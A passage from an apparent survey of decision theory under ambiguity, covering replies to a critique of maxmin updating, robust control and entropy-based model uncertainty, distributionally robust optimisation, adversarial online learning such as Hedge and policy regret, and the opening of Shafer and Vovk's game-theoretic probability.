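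Her best plan is to pay 3 and bet on black. If the price were 4, that plan would be worth only 2.67, so she would keep her money and bet on red. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, the urn and the prize are the same in both cases, and she cannot recover any fee she has paid. Yet she bets on black if she has paid and on red if she has not. An agent who updates every prior would bet on red either way. Foreseeing this, that agent would turn down the investment and settle for 3.33.

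### The replies

The journal's editors hoped the critique would start a debate and published several replies alongside it (Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues 2009, *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*).

Siniscalchi argues that the player in the information case pays for commitment and does not dislike information. If she chooses now instead of waiting, she gets no news, but she also ties herself to the bet she currently prefers. If she could commit herself to any plan, news could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it.

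He also points out that the news in this example is useless even to someone who can commit, because she can get the same two bets without it. In his own variant, the news is valuable only to a player who can commit. A player who chooses without the news can have "red or yellow" or a bet on black alone. A player who waits can claim the prize if the ball is yellow, and can choose between red and black if it is not. If she can commit to black, waiting gives her "black or yellow" and raises her lowest expected payoff from 3.33 to 6.67. If she cannot commit, she will switch to red, and her lowest expected payoff stays at 3.33.

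Al-Najjar and Weinstein had expected an appeal to commitment. They say that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is guarding against a craving he did not choose. A set of priors, by contrast, is a model the agent built to help her think, and she can change it if she dislikes the results. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should study only the preferences that survive such reflection. If she has thought it over and still prefers black beforehand and red afterwards, he argues, calling her irrational merely expresses a taste for dynamic consistency. This answers the charge of incoherence but offers much less to someone still deciding whether to adopt the maxmin rule. For that person, the rule's willingness to pay to avoid free information may be a good reason to reconsider.

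He concedes more on sunk costs. He notes that the fee affects the later bet only by determining which branch the player enters, and that she would bet differently on the two branches even if the fee were zero. But he shares the critics' discomfort with beliefs that depend on lost payoffs, and offers what he considers a better example against Hanany and Klibanoff.

Suppose the urn has 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the player will bet on red or black if told that the ball is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, she plans to bet on red and keeps every prior. After the news, her probability for black can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If yellow pays the same prize as a winning bet, betting on black is also an optimal plan, tied with red. To carry it out, she must discard every prior except the one that treats the three colours as equally likely, which makes her probability for black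 1/2. (With a slightly larger prior set, black is strictly best and almost the same thing happens.) She gets the same news in both problems but faces ambiguity only in the first. This is hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's account, in which ambiguity depends on how much information a person has and how good it is.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that the literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But he does not accept economists' usual idea of belief as the standard, because that idea already assumes probabilities. He prefers to start from Bewley's rule, which ranks two acts only when every prior agrees. Updating every prior then causes no reversal, because the player at the urn could not rank the original bets and still cannot rank red and black after the news.

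She must still choose something, however. Nehring illustrates his answer with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods each demand a different faith. A believer gets 9 if his own god exists and −11 if another one does, while an unbeliever gets −10 if any god exists. Someone who picks one of m faiths at random expects 20/m − 11 if there is a god, which is worse than −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. If there is no god, he gets −1 and the unbeliever gets 0. Nehring concludes that a person with no grounds for favouring one faith over the others should choose none of them. This makes the choice depend on which other faiths are available. Chernoff had complained of the same dependence in minimax regret, but Nehring accepts it.

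Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite replied. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, the three argued that a Bayesian cannot say "I don't know", and that acting on an arbitrary prior may itself be irrational. Hill cites them for the view that the advantages of sets of priors in handling evidence outweigh their problems over time. The three thus defend Ellsberg's choices without removing the reversal. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this and acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not answer basic questions such as what makes a belief reasonable.

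### Two out of three

None of the replies shows how an agent can use the maxmin rule with any set of priors and avoid both kinds of behaviour that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to. A maxmin agent can have only two of three things: consistent plans, updates that ignore unrealised branches, and an unrestricted choice of prior set. Siniscalchi's title refers to this choice. An agent who updates every prior can start from any set and ignore branches that did not occur, but she will sometimes abandon her plans. Under Epstein and Schneider's condition she keeps to her plans, but the condition excludes sets as natural as the one for Ellsberg's urn. Hanany and Klibanoff allow any set and preserve her plans by letting unrealised branches affect the update, as the infra-Bayesian update later did in a different way.

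## Robust control and the problem of choosing the prior set

An agent needs a prior set before it can update one. Suppose an investor chooses each quarter between a deposit that pays a certain 0.5% and a fund whose returns have averaged 2%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. She cares only about the expected return but doesn't fully trust that average. Under the maxmin rule, she buys the fund if the lowest mean return in her prior set is above 0.5%, and otherwise chooses the deposit.

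The set therefore determines the investor's decision. If it includes every possible distribution of returns, she will never buy any fund, and if it contains only one, she is an ordinary Bayesian again. Between these extremes, widening the set slightly can reverse the advice. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from an investor's choices, so it can't help an investor who hasn't yet decided what to choose.

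A set of priors derived from a person's choices reflects taste as well as evidence. Gilboa and Marinacci note that a person whose evidence allows every distribution in a large set may act on a smaller set inside it. But if the set must contain every distribution the evidence allows, they think the worst-case rule looks "almost paranoid".

### Disturbances with a price or a budget

Control engineers design machines that have to work under disturbances nobody can predict, such as gusts of wind acting on a drone. In H-infinity control, the engineer doesn't assign probabilities to the disturbances. She limits how much harm they can do in proportion to their size, which she measures by their energy, the sum of their squares over time. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching* (2026) states the requirement for a system that starts at rest. The controller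 achieves attenuation level γ if, for every disturbance of finite energy,

total cost ≤ γ² × energy of the disturbance.

The engineer can find such a controller by solving a zero-sum game. One player chooses the controls to minimise the cost minus γ² times the disturbance's energy, while an opponent chooses the disturbance to maximise the same quantity. The requirement holds if the opponent cannot make this quantity positive when the system starts at rest.

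In a one-step version of the game, with invented numbers, a drone is 3 metres off course. The controller applies a correction u, a gust adds w, and the loss is u² + (3 + u + w)². Without wind, the best correction is −1.5. Now suppose an opponent chooses the gust to maximize the loss minus γ²w², with γ² = 2. The controller's best correction is then −2, and the opponent's best reply is a gust of 1.

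| Correction | Cost with no gust | Cost with a gust of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| −2 | 5 | 8 |

The opponent's payoff is then 8 − 2 = 6, so the cost cannot exceed 6 + 2w² for a gust of any size. On a calm day, the controller's cost is 0.5 higher than it would be without this guarantee.

The opponent's disturbance can be limited instead of penalized. If gusts cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the best correction is again −2, and the worst-case cost is 8. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) describes the same correspondence in problems with many steps, where the version with a limit also has a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching, provided that the opponent's disturbance reaches the limit. The limit can apply to the disturbance as a whole, as in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (2026), or to each stage separately.

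Engineers thus replace the choice of a prior set with the choice of one number, γ. As γ² grows, the correction returns to −1.5. At γ² = 1 it is −3, which doubles the cost on a calm day to 9, and below 1 no correction can stop the opponent from gaining without limit. Choosing the smallest workable γ would ignore local conditions, because that value depends only on the machine and the cost function and would be the same in a sheltered valley and on a stormy coast.

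### An opponent who distorts one model

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted this game to agents who have a probability model but suspect that it is slightly wrong. In their version, the opponent replaces the agent's reference model Q with another distribution P, and they measure the change by relative entropy:

R(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)), summed over the states.

The relative entropy of P with respect to Q is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two models when P is true. It is zero if the models agree and grows as data from P become easier to tell apart from data from Q.

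Here, too, the opponent can have a budget or pay a price. With a budget η, the opponent may choose any P whose relative entropy is at most η. These distributions form a credal set, a "ball" around Q, and the agent follows the maxmin rule over it. With a price θ, the agent ranks acts by

min over P of [expected utility under P + θR(P‖Q)].

*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several such games to one another and to maxmin expected utility. The version with a penalty generally violates certainty-independence. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, it belongs to a wider family that Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatised by weakening that condition. The weaker axiom allows the ranking of two acts to change when the weight on the constant act mixed with both changes.

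In the version with a penalty, the opponent's best reply is to multiply each state's probability by exp(−u(s)/θ) and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. States with low utility become more probable, and a lower θ makes the change larger. If the returns on the fund are normally distributed, this lowers their mean by σ²/θ and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged.

Neither version determines the value of its parameter. Hansen and Sargent note in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that the axioms do not specify how heavily to penalize departures from the reference prior, just as the axioms of expected utility do not specify a utility function. They treat the worst-case distribution as a device for finding robust decisions, not as the agent's belief.

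Their approach also reduces the problem of inconsistent plans. If the agent doubts only the accuracy of one model, and the penalty for departing from that model applies period by period, her initial plan matches the one she would make later. If she also doubts which of several models is right, the two plans can differ. For that case, Hansen and Sargent propose a rule that works period by period but represents different preferences.

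### From a sample size to a worst-case mean

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification*, set the parameter by asking how easily the agent could have discovered from her data that her model was wrong. She has no reason to fear a model that the data clearly contradict, but she might fear one that a statistical test would often fail to distinguish from her own. They present this as a practical way to specify the set of priors in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

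Their measure is the detection error probability. Suppose either the reference model or the worst-case model produced the data, with equal probability, and a statistician picks the one under which the data are more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one.

For the fund, let the worst-case mean be δ standard deviations below 2%. The test then picks the model whose mean is closer to the sample average. The average of n independent returns has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the midpoint between the two means is δσ/2 away from each. The test errs when the average falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, which has probability

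Φ(−δ√n/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With 200 quarters of data and an error probability of 0.10, δ√200/2 must equal 1.28, so δ is about 0.181. The relative entropy between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is δ²/2 per observation, so the radius is about 0.0164. The worst-case mean is then 2 − 0.181 × 8, or about 0.55%. No distribution in the ball, normal or not, has a lower mean.

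| Quarters of data | Error probability | δ | Radius | Worst-case mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.0071 | 1.05% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.181 | 0.0164 | 0.55% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.0271 | 0.14% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.362 | 0.0657 | −0.90% |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.0041 | 1.28% |

With 200 quarters of data and an error probability of 0.10, the investor slightly prefers the fund to the deposit, but at 0.05 she keeps the deposit. A lower error probability makes her more cautious because the set then includes models that are easier to detect from the data.

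Anderson and colleagues use the method to study why shares have paid so much more than safe assets. In their model, investors who fear a shift of δ standard deviations earn up to an extra δ of average return per unit of standard deviation. The quarterly reward in the data is about 0.25, and ordinary risk aversion explains only a small part of it. With 200 quarters of data, the detection error probability is 0.24 for a shift of 0.1, about 0.08 for 0.2 and 0.002 for 0.4. They conclude that fear of hard-to-detect errors could explain a substantial part of the reward. It could explain all of the reward only if investors feared a shift of 0.25, which the test would miss only about 4% of the time.

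The authors concede that the test is "by design too simple". It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely and stops after a fixed amount of data. The agent also does not use new data to improve her reference model. They justify this by supposing that she discounts the future so heavily that the data needed to settle her doubts would arrive too late to matter.

### Neighbourhoods built from data

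Distributionally robust optimisation, a related field of operations research, also uses balls around a reference distribution. The reference is often the empirical distribution, which gives each past observation equal weight. A relative-entropy ball around it contains only distributions over values that have already occurred. If the fund's worst quarterly return on record was −20%, every distribution in the ball assigns zero probability to a return of −40%.

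A Wasserstein ball allows new values. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the probability from −20% to −40% uses up 0.2 points of the radius. For a cost that changes by a for each unit of the uncertain quantity, *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses a simple formula:

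worst-case expected cost = expected cost under the reference + radius × |a|.

For a power plant trading electricity at uncertain prices, *a* is proportional to the plant's net exposure to the market, so the formula penalises exposure. For the fund, a radius of 1.45 percentage points gives a worst-case mean of 0.55%, the same as the detection test gave.

The investor's original dilemma returns as the choice of a radius. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that the best achievable worst-case cost never falls as the radius grows. The statistician can set the radius by fixing a confidence level, say 95%, and making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with that probability. The worst-case cost is then an upper confidence bound on the chosen decision's cost on new data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein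 Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn with deriving such a radius in 2018 for distributions whose extreme values are rare enough.

Such radii can be much larger than necessary. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), they may depend on unknown features of the true distribution and be too conservative in finite samples. Practitioners therefore often try several radii on held-out data and keep the one that works best. This gives up the guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution, although a decision can perform well without that guarantee.

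Recent experiments differ on how much a large radius worsens results, partly because they measure different things. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026), a larger radius made the optimal cost rise steeply but also made the solutions more reliable on unseen data. A radius of 0.3 or more raised the average out-of-sample probability above 90%. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) found that an investor's final utility in simulated markets was stable for moderate radii and got worse only when the radius was very large. A more elaborate way of choosing the set does not always help. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* trained models to predict both from data, and found reliable calibration in controlled settings but no consistent improvement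 in the size of the radius or the value of the decisions.

### What the data cannot settle

Detection tests and confidence levels let the investor state her tolerance as an error rate instead of picking an arbitrary range of means. She can compare that rate with the one she uses in other problems and see how the set shrinks as data accumulate. But she still has to choose the rate, and the same rate can give different ranges under the two methods. With 200 quarters of data, a one-sided 90% confidence bound puts the fund's mean at 1.28% or more, while a detection error probability of 10% allows it to be as low as 0.55%. The second margin is exactly twice the first because the detection test's threshold lies halfway between the two means it compares.

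She must also trust the centre of the ball. If the fund changed its strategy last year, a longer record of its earlier returns gives her a smaller ball around the wrong mean. A wide enough ball might still contain the new distribution, but she cannot learn from the old data how wide it needs to be.

Even a well-chosen centre and radius can give the set the wrong shape. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a natural reference distribution gives each colour a probability of 1/3. A relative-entropy ball around it treats the colours alike, so red and black have the same lowest probability, and the player is indifferent between betting on red and on black. This set leaves out the one thing she knew for certain, that 30 of the 90 balls are red. She can restore that information by keeping only the distributions in the set that give red a probability of 1/3. Infra-Bayesianism builds its sets from constraints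 of this kind, called partial hypotheses, and needs no central distribution.

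## Online learning as repeated play against an adversary, since 1956

Every rule so far has treated a decision as if it were made only once. When the same decision is repeated, an agent can learn from earlier rounds, even if an opponent picks the state each time. Suppose the walker from the umbrella problem goes out on 10,000 days. A soaking is a loss of 1, carrying the umbrella is a loss of 0.5, and a dry walk without it is a loss of 0. A minimax walker takes the umbrella every day and loses 5,000 in total. If it rains on only 2,000 of those days, never taking the umbrella would have led to a total loss of 2,000.

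Online learning is the study of rules that close this gap. Under one such rule, the walker's expected total loss is at most 59 more than that of the better habit, always taking the umbrella or always leaving it, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. The excess is the walker's cumulative regret against the best fixed act.

### Hannan and Blackwell

A learner has to randomise to get such a guarantee. Suppose a learner guesses heads or tails in each of T rounds and loses 1 for every wrong guess. If the learner's method is deterministic, an opponent who knows it can make every guess wrong. The learner then loses T, although always guessing the more common side would have lost at most T/2. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits David Blackwell and James Hannan with the first learning rules that do as well as if the learner had known the long-run frequencies, and notes that all such rules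 sometimes randomise. As in a single game, randomising helps only if the opponent cannot see the learner's random draw for the current round before choosing.

Hannan forecast the weather for the US Army in China during the Second World War, sometimes by looking up past days that resembled the current one. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010), he agreed with Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that this was something like playing against the past, which is the idea behind the strategy he published in 1957. In each round, the learner counts how often each state has occurred, treats those frequencies as a prior, and plays a smoothed version of the best act for that prior. Without smoothing, a tiny change in the counts can switch the learner from one act to another, and an opponent can exploit this by keeping the counts near the switching point. One way to smooth is to add random noise to the counts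 before choosing an act.

Hannan's benchmark was the Bayes envelope, the lowest average loss available to someone who knows in advance how often each state will occur. The walker's envelope is 0.2 if it rains on 20% of days and 0.5 if it rains on 60%. Hannan proved that the learner's average loss eventually exceeds the envelope by no more than an arbitrarily small amount.

This work grew out of Wald's theory. Hannan's supervisor, Herbert Robbins, had studied how to lower the total risk across many statistical problems of the same form when all the data are available at the start. Hannan took on the harder case in which the problems arrive one at a time. Few people noticed his results until computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s.

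Blackwell (1956) studied games in which each round yields a list of numbers instead of a single payoff, in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*. Rigollet and Forrow (2015) present these games as a generalisation of zero-sum games in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*. A set of such lists is approachable if the player can bring the long-run average payoff as close to it as desired, whatever the opponent does. A closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has one that puts the expected payoff inside the set.

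To apply this to guessing, let the two numbers be the agent's regret for not having named heads and for not having named tails. The target is the set in which neither average is positive. An agent who knew the probability of heads could name the more likely side and keep both expected regrets at or below zero, so the target is approachable. No strategy guarantees this in a single round against every answer. If the agent guesses by tossing a fair coin and the answer is heads, the expected regret for not having named heads is 0.5.

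Blackwell's player finds the point of the target closest to the average payoff so far and draws a hyperplane through it that separates the target from the average. The player then solves an ordinary zero-sum game to find a mixed act whose expected payoff falls on the target's side of the hyperplane, whatever the opponent does. Lecture notes from Columbia University show that if no payoff vector is longer than 1, the squared distance from the average to the target after t rounds is at most 4/t. After 10,000 rounds, the distance is therefore at most 0.02.

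Blackwell later saw that his theory also proves Hannan's result. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) shows how to convert algorithms for either problem into algorithms for the other. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) establishes the same kind of equivalence between approachability and a newer goal, making the average gradient of the losses tend to zero.

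### Hedge

Suppose the walker now consults N experts, which may be weather forecasters or fixed habits such as always taking the umbrella. In each round, the learner assigns a probability to each expert and follows one drawn at random. The adversary chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each expert, and the learner then sees all the losses. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire named the following algorithm Hedge, and it is also called exponential weights.

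1. Give every expert a weight of 1, and choose a learning rate η above 0.
2. In each round, follow each expert with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), and return to step 2.

With three experts and η = 0.5, each expert starts with probability 1/3. If their losses in the first round are 0, 1 and 1, their weights become 1, 0.607 and 0.607, and their probabilities become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27.

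The proof of Hedge's guarantee follows the total weight W, which starts at N. Let L be the learner's total expected loss over T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best expert. In a round where the learner's expected loss is m, the update multiplies W by the average of exp(−η × loss) under the learner's probabilities. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding puts this average at or below exp(−ηm + η²/8) for losses between 0 and 1. Multiplying over all the rounds gives

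final W ≤ N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

The best expert's own weight ends at exp(−ηL*), and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so

exp(−ηL*) ≤ N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts. A large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N/T), where their sum is smallest:

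L − L* ≤ √(T ln N/2).

| Experts | Rounds | Greatest cumulative regret against the best expert | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 |

The proof holds however the adversary picks the losses, as long as the choice does not depend on the learner's current draw. The bound grows slowly as experts are added, because it depends on their number only through its logarithm. Setting η requires knowing T, but a learner who doesn't know T can restart the algorithm after runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, which raises the bound by a constant factor.

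### Why the guarantee is less pessimistic

In the experts problem, minimax on total loss cannot distinguish between strategies, because the adversary can set every expert's loss to 1 in each of the T rounds, giving every strategy a worst-case loss of T. Hedge's guarantee is informative because it bounds loss relative to the best expert, whose loss also depends on the adversary's choices. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge loses at most 107 more than the best expert, so its loss is at most 4,107 if the best expert loses 4,000, and at most 607 if the best expert loses 500.

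For the walker with two habits, the bound is √(10,000 × ln 2/2), or about 59.

| Rainy days out of 10,000 | Always take the umbrella | Always leave it | Hedge, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 59 |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,059 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,059 |

A walker who strictly followed minimax would still take the umbrella every day, because Hedge loses slightly more than 5,000 if it always rains. Hedge involves the same kind of tradeoff as Hodges and Lehmann's compromise, but doesn't require a guessed prior.

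Savage's statewise regret would set a much stricter benchmark. Over many rounds, the state is the whole sequence of weather, and the best response is to take the umbrella on exactly the rainy days. No learner can match that. If a fair coin decides the weather each day, every strategy has an expected loss of 5,000, while someone with perfect foresight would lose about 2,500. Online learning's guarantee relies on a weaker benchmark, the best single habit or expert.

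Chernoff's objection to minimax regret is also weaker here. With a fixed η, the ratio of the probabilities Hedge assigns to two experts depends only on those experts' past losses, so adding a third expert doesn't change which of the two has the higher probability.

### The worst-case distribution

Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, applied the minimax theorem to online learning, much as Wald had applied it to statistics. They start with the last round. The adversary gives up nothing by choosing a distribution instead of a single state, since a distribution can put all its weight on one state. By a version of von Neumann's theorem, the adversary also gives up nothing by announcing this distribution first, and the learner then plays the act with the lowest expected loss. Repeating the argument for each earlier round leaves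 the adversary with one joint distribution P over whole sequences of states. The lowest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee is therefore

max over P of E[sum of the lowest expected losses, round by round, given the past − total loss of the best fixed act].

P is the counterpart of Wald's least favourable prior. The result requires bounded, continuous losses that are convex in the learner's choice, or a learner who may randomise.

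Any particular P gives a lower bound on the regret that learners can guarantee. Suppose that in each of 10,000 rounds, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each of ten experts loses 0 or 1. Every learner and every expert then has an expected total loss of 5,000. Each expert's total has a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of the ten totals is on average about 77 below 5,000. No learner can therefore guarantee a regret below about 77, so Hedge's bound of 107 leaves little room for improvement.

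However, a strategy that replies well to one distribution may do badly against others. Always following the first expert is a best reply to the coins, but its regret could be 10,000 on other sequences. The rule "always reject" had the same defect in the inspection problem.

Abernethy and colleagues show that an adversary can also pick a distribution that gives the benchmark a larger loss than the learner. Suppose the learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 and loses the distance between the prediction and the truth. The adversary draws the first of 100 numbers from the bottom hundredth of the range, the second from the next hundredth, and so on. A learner who knows this loses about 0.25 in total, while the benchmark, the best fixed prediction, loses about 25. They also show that the worst distribution often differs from round to round.

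Their method gives upper bounds on regret without constructing an algorithm. Regret grows no faster than √T for many classes of acts, including any finite list of experts, and no faster than log T when the loss curves strongly enough, as squared error does.

### When the learner sees only its own loss

Under bandit feedback, named after slot machines, a learner finds out only the loss of the act it chose. Someone who tries one restaurant each night, for example, does not find out how good the others would have been. Peter Auer and colleagues adapted exponential weights to this setting in the Exp3 algorithm. The learner estimates the chosen act's loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing that act, and every other act's loss as 0. If the learner picks an act with probability 0.1 and loses 0.4, the estimate is 4. The learner picks this act one time in ten and estimates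 its loss as 0 the rest of the time, so the estimate averages 0.4, the act's true loss.

These estimates vary a great deal, so the guarantee is weaker. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives Exp3's regret bound as √(7Tk ln k) for k acts and T rounds. With ten acts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,270, compared with 107 when the learner sees every loss. The best possible rate is proportional to √(kT). Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that the rate is the same when each act's rewards follow fixed probabilities.

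### Adversaries that react

Kosoy calls the goal in adversarial bandit problems "modest", because it accounts only for what a different act would have earned in a single round. This matters when the learner's acts affect what the adversary does later. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the following losses for the learner.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
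| Cooperate | 0.25 | 1 |
| Defect | 0 | 0.75 |

The opponent cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a learner who always cooperates loses 25, while one who always defects loses 74.25. Yet the defector has no regret in the usual sense, because cooperating against the same sequence of moves would have lost 0.25 more in each round. The cooperator has a regret of 25, because defecting against an opponent who cooperated every time would have lost nothing. Hedge therefore learns to defect.

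Arora and colleagues trace the problem to the definition. Write f_t(x₁, ..., x_t) for the loss in round t after the learner has played acts x₁ to x_t. The usual benchmark is

min over acts y of Σ f_t(x₁, ..., x_{t−1}, y).

It describes an impossible situation in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual acts while the learner secretly plays y. A learner could even lower this regret by provoking the adversary into making every act equally bad. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with

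min over acts y of Σ f_t(y, ..., y).

This is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the start, with the adversary reacting to y. By this measure, the defector has a regret of 49.25 and the cooperator has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that the usual measure has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can keep policy regret low by playing each act for a batch of rounds and treating the batch's average loss as one observation. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a batch depend on the previous batch. Against the copying opponent, the average loss per round is about 0.25 in a long batch of cooperation and about 0.75 in a long batch of defection, so the learner learns to cooperate. With Exp3, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). For two acts, m = 1 and a million rounds of play,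 each batch is about 47 rounds long, and the main term of the regret bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 a round.

No such guarantee is possible against an adversary with unlimited memory. Suppose a farmer can sow either of two crops, and one of them, if sown in the first season, poisons the soil so that every later harvest fails, whichever crop is sown. A farmer who doesn't know which crop is harmful and chooses by coin toss loses an average of 49.5 of the next 99 harvests. The usual regret is zero, because both crops do equally well in each later season. The policy regret is 49.5, because sowing the safe crop every season would have lost nothing. Arora and colleagues use an adversary of this kind to prove that every learner's policy regret can grow in proportion to T.

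### Lasting consequences

Reinforcement learning studies agents whose acts change the state they will face later, as the farmer's did. A guarantee like Hedge's would be useful here, ensuring that such agents can compete with the best policy in some class without any assumption about the environment. Learning theorists call such guarantees agnostic, in contrast to those that rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) report in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires an impractical amount of data and that only very simple problems have good bounds.

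One obstacle is that the learner can find out how well a policy does only by following it. Suppose a lock opens after the correct sequence of 20 left or right turns and gives no sign of progress until then. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so the learner needs about half a million attempts on average. Hedge, by contrast, could handle a million experts with little extra regret because the learner saw every expert's loss after each round.

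The problem is easier if acts change the state according to fixed probabilities and there are few states. An adversary with a limited memory fits this description badly. Arora and colleagues note that using each possible recent history as a state makes the number of states exponential in the length of the memory. With ten acts and a memory of five rounds, there are 100,000 states. They also cite Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, who proved that an agent can learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes, which the farmer's field does not.

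### Smoothed adversaries

Another way to weaken the adversary is to limit how precisely it can choose the state. A σ-smooth adversary may pick any distribution whose density relative to a fixed base distribution is at most 1/σ, and the state is then drawn at random from the chosen distribution.

An adversary that can choose numbers with unlimited precision has a lot of power when there are infinitely many experts. Suppose the learner sees a number between 0 and 1 in each round and must say whether it lies above an unknown threshold. An unrestricted adversary can always show the midpoint of the range of thresholds still possible, then declare correct whichever answer the learner thought less likely. The learner has at least an even chance of being wrong in every round, although some threshold fits all the answers. Treating each threshold as an expert does not help, because the ln N term in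 the regret bound is infinite.

Now suppose the adversary is σ-smooth with σ = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution, so the probability that a number falls in any given interval is at most ten times the interval's length. After ten successful halvings, the remaining range is 1/1,024 wide, and the next number falls inside it at most 1% of the time. A learner can then run Hedge on a grid of 100,000 evenly spaced thresholds. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret against the best threshold on the grid is at most 240. The best threshold overall may lie between two grid points, but it disagrees with the neighbouring grid points only about numbers that fall in the same gap. With probability about 99%, no gap contains ten or more of the 10,000 numbers, so the total regret stays below 250.

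Kosoy and Pathak report more general results of this kind. Smoothness makes online learning as easy as learning from independent random samples, and it allows efficient algorithms if the learner has a routine that finds the best hypothesis for any data. They observe that the σ-smooth distributions form a credal set, so a smoothed adversary is restricted in the same way as the imagined opponent in maxmin expected utility. The learner knows this set from the start and competes with the best hypothesis in hindsight. In their own bandit problem, the learner must discover the set but competes only with the best worst-case value the true set allows, which they consider an easier benchmark.

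## Game-theoretic probability and betting against Reality

Hedge's guarantee compares a learner with the best expert in hindsight. Another way to test forecasts against an adversary is to let a gambler bet at the odds they imply. If the gambler gets rich, the forecasts were bad. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on this idea, in which the law of large numbers describes what a gambler can force in a game where an opponent freely picks every outcome.

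### Ville's gambler

The idea goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. Richard von Mises had defined the probability of heads as its limiting frequency in a long sequence of tosses, and required that no rule for selecting tosses based on earlier results could change this frequency. No sequence meets this requirement for every possible rule, because some rule always happens to select only heads. Wald repaired the definition by allowing only a countable list of rules.

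*Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (Ville 2009, written in 1955) describes a gap that Ville found in this repair. A sequence can pass every test on Wald's list even though its frequency of heads approaches 1/2 from one side only, which happens with probability zero for a fair coin. Ville therefore replaced the selection rules with betting strategies, called martingales, that can change the stake before every toss. For any property of probability zero, he could construct a strategy that wins an unlimited amount if the sequence has that property.

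In *Probability and Finance as a Game* (2001), Shafer and Vovk turned Ville's idea into a general framework for probability. They rebuilt the framework in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), after fifteen more years of research, and added new methods of prediction and testing.

### The betting protocol

The basic game has three players. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1, and each round has four steps.

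1. Forecaster announces a price p between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains.
2. Skeptic chooses a number of tickets, s, which is negative if she wants to bet against rain.
3. Reality chooses the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather.
4. Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p).

Suppose the price is 0.3 and Skeptic buys two tickets. She gains 1.4 if it rains and loses 0.6 if it stays dry. She may never place a bet that could make her capital negative. All the players see each move as it happens, so Reality knows both the price and the bet before choosing the weather.

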